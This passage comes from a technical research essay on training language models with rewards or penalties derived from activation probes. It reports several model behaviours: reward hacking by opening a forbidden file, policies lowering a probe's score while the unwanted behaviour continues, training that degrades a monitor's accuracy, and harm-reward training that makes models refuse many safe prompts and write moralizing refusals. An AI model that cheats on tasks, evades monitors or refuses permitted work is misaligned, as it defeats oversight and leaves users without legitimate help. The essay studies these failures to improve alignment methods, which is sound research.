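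new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(s(y)/k) / constant

For small changes, rewarding the score raises the average of any feature by that feature's covariance with the score, divided by k. If t and f are independent, t rises by α × (variance of t)/k and f rises by β × (variance of f)/k. For the same weight in the score, a feature that already varies more in the model's outputs therefore rises more.

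In the example with independent features, f has four times the variance of t. If the model's outputs have the same variances, early training with the mean difference raises f by 2.4 units for each unit it raises t. With the filter, it raises f by 0.21 units.

If f and t agree on 95 percent of the model's outputs, the choice of direction matters much less at first. Both directions raise f by about one unit per unit of t. Even a direction with no weight on f raises it by 0.9 units per unit of t, because outputs with high t usually have high f too. A rise in the correlate during training therefore does not by itself show that the probe was contaminated.

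Raising the probe score through the concept can also become harder during training. If t records only whether an answer is true, it cannot rise further once every answer is true, but a graded correlate such as confidence may continue to rise.

#### Why the cheaper shortcut does not always win

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give an example in which the intended effort is the best strategy even though other efforts raise each score faster. A teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework.

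To match one hour of studying, a student needs 40 minutes of each shortcut, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the best strategy by balancing the weights on the two grades. If the shortcuts added 5 points per hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile.

The same idea suggests combining several probes that respond to different correlates. Suppose the reward is the sum of n probe scores, each with weight α on the concept and weight β on its own correlate. Raising the concept increases all n scores, while raising one correlate increases only one. Training then favors that correlate only if

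q/p < β/(nα)

With five such probes, the threshold for the mean difference at 95 percent agreement falls from 97 to 19 percent. The calculation depends on the probes reading different correlates. Probes fitted to the same examples will often share a correlate, and raising it increases all five scores.

The condition also changes if the concept produces the correlate. Efthymiou and colleagues count such indirect effects. In their example, a better diet lowers cholesterol, and both reduce the risk of heart disease. Similarly, a model that gets more facts right may sound more confident as a result. If each unit of t produces c units of f, training favors raising f directly only if

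q/p < β/(α + cβ)

With c = 0.9, the mean difference's threshold falls from 97 to 52 percent. If the model can raise f only through t, the correlate does no harm.

Researchers already take into account that some behaviors are easier to learn than others when they design rewards. Prasad and colleagues expected their model to learn good retractions more easily than good corrections, because a correction must also supply the right fact. They added a constraint to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40.

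### What else in training opposes the correlate

A penalty on drift from the original model opposes all changes, including the intended ones. In the KL calculation above, the penalty strength k cancels out of the ratio between the rise in f and the rise in t, so a stronger penalty makes both rises smaller but does not at first change their ratio.

The penalty also restrains changes only on the texts where researchers measure it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* applies it to ordinary instruction-following exchanges to preserve the model's general abilities, so it does not directly oppose changes in how the model answers the harmful prompts used for training.

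A suitable drift penalty can nevertheless guarantee an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves this for a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the original model's behavior. The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the model's behavior has moved.

For single outputs, the reasoning is short. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, and let r be their correlation. Then

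proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward on those outputs. Let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Training that moves the distribution by D can raise the average error by at most D, so

rise in true reward ≥ (rise in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

In the example with 95 percent agreement, the mean difference's score correlates with t at 0.94. If the score rises by 0.4 standard deviations while D is 0.5, the concept must rise by at least 0.24. If the score rises by 1 while D reaches 3, the lower bound is slightly negative, so the concept is not guaranteed to rise.

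The bound holds whatever the correlate is and however easily training can raise it, but it requires an estimate of the true correlation on the original model's outputs, and so reliable labels for them. Reinforcement learning on language models normally penalizes the KL divergence between the trained and original models' choices at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two models reach. This prevented reward hacking more effectively in four realistic settings, including traffic control and language-model training.

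Other parts of the reward can reduce the incentive to produce particular correlates. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so nonsense that scores well on the probe receives little reward. But a clear, relevant and confidently false answer could still get high ratings for both.

A task reward discourages the correlate if confident errors lose points. But when researchers penalize a feature that helps with the task, the task reward encourages the model to get around the penalty. Fel and colleagues analyze this in a two-layer linear network after removing the direction that encodes an unwanted feature. Further training builds a new encoding of the feature along directions that the output layer already reads. This encoding initially grows at a rate proportional to how much the feature would improve the network's predictions, so a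 feature useless for the task does not return this way.

### Why accuracy before training offers little protection

A probe's accuracy describes its performance on a particular set of examples. Training changes the model's outputs, so the mix of examples the probe scores also changes.

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference and the filter are so accurate overall because f and t disagree on only 5 percent of examples. If training made f and t disagree on half of the outputs, accuracy would fall as follows, even with the same probe and threshold:

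| Direction | Accuracy when 5% disagree | Accuracy when 50% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 97.6% | 76% |
| Filter | 98.4% | 85% |
| Direction that ignores f | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The direction that was least accurate before training becomes the most accurate. It overtakes the mean difference when disagreements exceed about 11 percent, and the filter when they exceed about 18 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a proxy, which must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a particular base model. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes when the controlled cars followed a model of human driving. Optimizing average speed broke this correlation and produced a lower true reward than the model of human driving did.

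A probe can also be highly accurate but give no useful signal for training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes probes that classify held-out tasks well but give almost the same reward to every task that the current model generates, which leaves little basis for selecting among them. Similarly, a truth probe could separate true and false statements across a large dataset but be unable to rank several answers to one difficult question.

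No realistic test could rule out every way of exploiting a score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if increasing its average value can never reduce the average true reward. They found that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. A harmful change therefore exists for almost any imperfect proxy, but a given training run may never reach it.

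### Rewarding a direction the network does use

Suppose a probe reads the direction a network uses to represent truth and gives no weight to any correlate. The argument about correlates would not apply to it, but training could still optimize its score too far.

With the direct gradient, training would make a lasting change similar to the temporary one that steering produces. Adding a truth direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations made the model treat false statements as true. A reward for higher truth scores would push the activations for a false statement the same way, and the push would have more effect if the network uses the direction. The model could come to represent its own false claims as true, which would raise its score.

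When the reward selects among outputs using a probe on a frozen copy of the original model, it favors claims that the original model represented as true. This may improve accuracy if that model often represented the correct answer but gave a wrong one. But false claims that it represented as true would earn the same reward as facts, because the probe measures only what the model represents as true.

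A linear score also has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it after the activations have left the range of the probe's fitting data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* uses a penalty that falls to zero once a token's score passes a fixed margin, so it doesn't reward further increases. Training can still reach that margin by changing a correlate.

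## What happened when models were trained on probe-derived signals

Most of the relevant experiments come from Goodfire, which develops methods for training on probe-derived signals and therefore has an interest in their success. The experiments differ in the direction, how the probe's score is used to update the weights, and the task.

### Penalizing a direction in an image classifier

Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction most directly. They trained a classifier to tell land birds from waterbirds on their 2,066 photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, so it could succeed by recognizing the background alone. In the test pictures, each bird appeared once on each background, giving four combinations of bird type and background.

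Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A classifier that used only the background would get every bird right in two groups and none in the other two. Its average accuracy would be 50 percent and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

To discourage this shortcut, Fel and colleagues penalized the classifier for relying on a background direction v. For a linear classifier with weight vector r, and activations centred on zero, the penalty is

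penalty = λ × (r · v)² × (variance of the activations along v)

The penalty is zero when moving an activation along v leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The experiment compared two choices of v, the mean difference and the logistic-regression direction, using the same λ and keeping the network's activations frozen. Both directions were fitted to the same pictures, in which bird type and background were unrelated. Penalizing the mean difference gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the logistic-regression direction. Accuracy fell as the angle between the penalized direction and the mean difference grew.

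The gap is consistent with the difference between a filter and a pattern. Bird type cannot have contaminated either direction, because it was unrelated to the background in the fitting data. In the two-dimensional example with independent features, where t stands for the background, a classifier that avoids the penalty along the mean difference (1, 0) has to ignore t. A classifier with weights along (1.92, 2.81) avoids the penalty along the filter (2.81, −1.92), but when its weights are scaled to length one, its output still changes by 0.56 for every unit of t.

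Part of the gap may come from a weaker penalty along the filter. In the same example, the variance is 0.94 along the filter and 2.69 along the mean difference, so the same λ penalizes reliance along the filter only about a third as strongly. Tuning λ separately for each direction would show how much of the gap this explains.

The logistic-regression direction is also only one possible probe, and the least-squares filter did much worse. Fel and colleagues' scale runs from filters to mean differences and beyond. A direction slightly past the mean difference on that scale did about 1.5 points better than the mean difference with a nonlinear classifier, but no better with a linear one. A logistic probe with a stronger penalty on its weights would lie closer to the mean difference, so it might lose less accuracy.

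This result shows that a direction chosen to detect a concept can be a worse training signal than one that follows how the activations change with the concept. It does not directly predict what happens when training rewards a score, because the penalty acts on what the classifier relies on.

### Chest X-rays and sycophancy

Fel and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for training on balanced data.

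Penalizing the mean difference between images with and without a drain closed most of this gap. Penalizing eight directions together worked better than penalizing one, and in some cases matched or exceeded training on balanced data. A drain can enter from either side and follow different courses, so one direction may not describe it fully. But the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

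Their sycophancy experiment separates detection from control more clearly. Preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the language model OLMo 3 more likely to change its answer when a user objects. Yet a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1 percent of the training examples.

Fel and colleagues compared three mean-difference directions by steering and kept the one that could move the rate of changed answers anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. On the training data, the highest scores along this direction went mostly to formatting and sentence boundaries, a pattern that looked no more meaningful than a random direction's. Removing 30,000 high-scoring pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Using the score to adjust the reward for each example achieved little more than lowering the learning rate.

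In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, penalizing reliance on the same direction kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved most of the benchmark gains. The direction could therefore control what the models learned from the harmful training examples even though it could not identify them. All three candidate directions were mean differences, so the experiment did not test how probe weights would perform.

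### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues also tested probe scores in reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. The prompt stated only a range containing the target. The target itself was in a file that the instructions forbade opening. The model could succeed without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

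A solution on the nth attempt received a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure received 0. With this reward alone, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

The researchers then subtracted a probe-based penalty from the reward. The penalty was the highest score of any token in a run, standardized within a group of 32 runs and multiplied by up to 0.4. Every version based on fitted directions nearly eliminated the forbidden behavior within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96 to 98 percent of problems honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three repetitions.

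A short calculation shows how strong the penalty could be. Suppose the score takes one value for runs that open the file and a lower value for the rest. If a share p of the group opens it, the two standardized values differ by

1 / √(p(1 − p))

This is at least 2, so at full strength, opening the file reduces reward by at least 0.8 relative to leaving it closed. At p = 0.15 the reduction is about 1.12, which is more than the maximum reward for a solution. The model would then get less reward by opening the file than by leaving it closed, even if it never solved a problem honestly.

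This result is evidence against pessimism about probe-derived rewards in general. The probes were imperfect, but training against them removed the targeted behavior and improved honest performance. The setting was also favorable, because opening a file is a distinct act, the original model usually avoided it, and honest solutions could earn the full task reward. A model that only changed some correlate of cheating would have gained less.

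The model also learned more than to avoid one file name. On chess puzzles with a forbidden file of solutions, which it had not seen in training, the original model opened the file in 30 percent of runs and solved 26 percent honestly. After training with the probe penalties, it opened the file in at most 0.4 percent and solved 48 to 71 percent honestly. Some of this gain came from honest attempts replacing cheating. But the original model solved only about 37 percent of the puzzles on which it did not cheat, so honest play improved too.

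The experiment doesn't show whether the logistic probe or the mean difference gives the better direction, because Fel and colleagues derived them from different data. They fitted the probe to the tokens where the original model began permitted and forbidden actions, and computed the mean difference from synthetic examples of honest and dishonest software work. The best chess result came from a frozen scorer, but that comparison may also involve a change of model, because they identify the scorer as the larger Qwen3.6-35B in one place and as the frozen base model in another.

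Success on this task does not guarantee success elsewhere. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies trained against a probe can shift their outputs so that the probe's score falls while the unwanted behavior continues.

### A harmfulness score as the whole reward

In the file experiment, a task reward still defined success, but Fel and colleagues also tried using a harmfulness score as the entire reward. Using only harmful prompts, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal behavior disabled. A KL penalty kept the models' behavior on ordinary requests close to the original.

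Their main method scored answers with the mean difference between harmful and safe answers, computed on a frozen copy of the original model. They compared it with the method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which sends the gradient through a continually updated linear probe. An automated grader rated from 0 to 1 how fully each answer met the harmful request.

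| Model and training | Harm | Harm on held-out prompts | Safe prompts answered | Held-out safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 0.73 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 0.72 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
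| Llama, gradient through probe | 0.19 | 0.30 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated measured harm, but the models refused 14 to 20 percent of the safe prompts from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusal. Mistral's 20 percent partly reflects how Fel and colleagues chose among training checkpoints. They took the one with the lowest harm score that kept 95 percent of general performance and answered at least 80 percent of these prompts, so 20 percent was the highest refusal rate allowed. On safe prompts not used to choose the checkpoint, Mistral refused 33 percent and Llama 19 percent.

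The long runs that ended in moralizing passages and repeated refusals made the problem worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, measured harm was still 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts had grown to the length limit. Mistral answered only 40 percent of the safe prompts, and Llama answered only 58 percent.

#### Whether the reward strengthened a correlate

The direction may have given weight to refusal itself. If the safe answers used to compute the mean difference contained warnings or refusals more often than the harmful ones, those features would lower the score. Training would then reward a correlate of harmlessness, because a moralizing answer would earn more reward than an equally harmless answer that helps the user.

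But a perfect harm detector could have led to the same behavior, because refusals and empty moral lectures are harmless. Training used only harmful prompts, so it did not reward the models for answering safe requests that resembled dangerous ones. The KL penalty covered ordinary instructions and may not have preserved the models' answers to these borderline requests. The automated grader also rated the answers from late in training harmless, so the score still tracked harm.

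Comparing the scores of refusals and helpful, harmless answers to the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If refusals consistently score higher, the direction rewards refusal beyond its effect on harm. If both score the same, the problem is that the objective omits helpfulness. The existing results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

A model can satisfy a harmfulness probe without refusing. In the original experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of responses at the selected checkpoints. The models more often changed the subject, gave useless placeholder answers or produced disrupted text. For example, one model responded to a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

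In that kind of recipe, a newly fitted harmfulness probe scored the word "bomb" highest. The paper treats this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the recipe is harmless, so the probe may just be responding to a word that often accompanies harm. If so, this is a more direct example of a probe reading a correlate than the refusals are.

#### Separating direction, gradient route and frozen scorer

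The comparison in the table changes the direction, the gradient route and the scoring model at once. It also changes how training assigns credit to individual tokens, and Fel and colleagues searched over more settings for the reward than for the probe penalty. Their additional experiments come closer to varying the three main factors one at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
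|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer or current model | Mean difference, training only selects outputs | Harm on held-out prompts is 0.01 for both in Mistral, and 0.03 or 0.02 in Llama |
| Mean difference or probe-based scorer | Frozen scorer, training only selects outputs | With a compliant opening forced on the model, harm is 0.04 or 0.31–0.32 in Mistral, and 0.02 or 0.32–0.44 in Llama |
| Selection only or a direct gradient | The same probe | The original probe's AUROC ends at 0.84–0.86 or 0.58–0.64 |

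Freezing the scorer therefore made little difference over these 50 updates. Refusal rates were also the same in Mistral. Llama, however, answered 86 percent of the safe prompts with the frozen scorer and 80 percent with its own activations.

The choice of scorer mattered much more for harm. This is surprising because a more accurate detector should have an advantage when training only selects among outputs and the other features vary independently. Fel and colleagues argue that the reward should follow the signal the concept writes into the activations. But their comparison used training settings selected for the mean difference, with one run per setting. The mean difference could also have lowered harm more by giving weight to refusal, and a lower harm score cannot rule this out because refusing lowers harm.

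Training had the clearest effect on monitoring when the gradient passed through the probe. The original probe became much less accurate, whether or not the researchers updated the training probe. Newly fitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so the activations still encoded harmfulness. Adding a direct gradient to an otherwise similar output-based objective lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

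The way the probe's signal reached the model also affected behavior. With a direct gradient through a fixed probe, measured harm stalled at 0.53 to 0.62. When the same probe was used only to select outputs, harm fell quickly, but for a time the Llama model refused almost every safe prompt. With a direct gradient through a continually updated probe, harm fell to 0.05 to 0.07 at the original method's strength, but the models answered only 36 to 52 percent of safe prompts. Excessive refusal is not specific to mean differences or to frozen scorers.

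### Rewards for correcting invented claims

Prasad and colleagues report that their method made Gemma-3-12B-IT 58 percent less likely to invent facts. One probe, a small transformer, marks the tokens that make up a factual claim. Another combines activations from two layers to estimate whether the claim is false. The reward probes then grade the model's response.

The 58 percent includes much more than the effect of training on the policy. In the full system, the trained model writes 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim, and the probes choose among them. The model then continues its answer with the chosen correction or retraction in view. Prasad and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts:

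- 10 percentage points came from the trained model inventing fewer claims in the first place.
- 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections and retractions on the rest of the answer.
- 13 came from correcting or retracting the invented claims themselves.

Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31 percent, roughly half of the headline result, with the same monitoring and inserted responses but no training on the probe reward.

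The evaluation also lacks a fully independent set of labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model that labeled the data for the probes, also graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels agree by construction. Their manual audit of the results provides some outside evidence, but a correlate that Gemini regularly mistakes for truth could raise both the reward and the measured improvement.

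A model could avoid false claims by becoming vague, but two checks gave no sign that the trained model became much less informative. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9 percent of 1,000 blind comparisons that considered completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. Neither check measured whether the trained model used a more confident tone when it was wrong.

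Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to select among responses from the untrained model. The share of successful corrections and retractions kept rising as they increased the number of candidates to 256. If the highest scores had mainly reflected a misleading correlate, stronger selection should eventually have chosen worse responses. At 256 candidates, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to rate its own responses in words. This is good evidence that the probe scores remain informative under selection, although Gemini again graded the outcomes.

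### Toxicity and honesty

Models also improved in experiments outside Goodfire. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) generated five replies to each toxic comment with Gemma-3-1B. They selected the least and most toxic replies with a logistic-regression probe, then used preference training to teach the model to favor the least toxic ones. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 percent to 14 percent with one probe and to 15 percent with ten.

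Training with a text classifier instead lowered the share to 11 percent. The same classifier had labeled the probes' fitting data and graded the final replies, so the comparison favored the classifier and could not reveal the classifier's errors. The test used one training run and 100 prompts, so the gap between 11 and 14 percent is three replies.

Wehner and Fritz also sent a direct gradient through fixed probes while training the model to imitate toxic comments. The share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 percent with ordinary training and to 35 percent with the probe penalty. The gradient route alone cannot explain the difference between the two experiments' results, because the other experiment rewarded less toxic replies, while this one trained the model on toxic text.

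The closest result on truth is the honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*. The experiment trained probes on labeled honest and deceptive answers from Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors. It then trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with a penalty for signs of deception that the probes detected in its answers, and evaluated it on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

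The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise in a prompt. The score rose even though new linear probes fitted to the original training data had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK, compared with 0.99 on data similar to that training data. A training signal can thus improve behavior in a new setting where its accuracy is limited.

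The paper chose the checkpoints with the highest honesty scores on the same 100 MASK prompts, which probably exaggerates the gain. MASK also measures whether a model's answers match its beliefs, so a model that believes something false can still score as honest. The result therefore does not show that the reward made the model's answers more accurate.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies rewards a model for its score on a truth probe with a known weight on a specific correlate, then tracks truth and the correlate separately. The bird experiment controls the correlate, but it penalizes the model's reliance on it rather than rewarding a probe score. The language-model experiments measure whether behavior improved, but they do not vary how strongly the probe responds to anything other than its target.

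A decisive version of the experiment could use truth and confident tone as the two labels. Researchers would create three datasets of answers, in which the labels are unrelated, agree on 95 percent of examples, or always agree. They would fit two directions to each dataset, one by mean difference and one by logistic regression. They would then train models with each direction, in some runs by using its score to select outputs and in others by sending a gradient through the score. They would compare models that had moved equally far from the original, so that differences in training strength would not determine the result.

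People who have reliable answers and did not help label the probe data would judge whether the trained models' claims were true. Other raters would judge how confident the claims were, without knowing which were correct. The questions should include some that the original model cannot answer, because selection cannot favor true answers that the model never produces.

Another set of runs would use the verified truth labels as the reward. Confidence may rise in these runs too, because the model's true answers tend to sound more confident. If confidence rose more under the probe rewards at the same accuracy, that would be evidence that training had strengthened the correlate.
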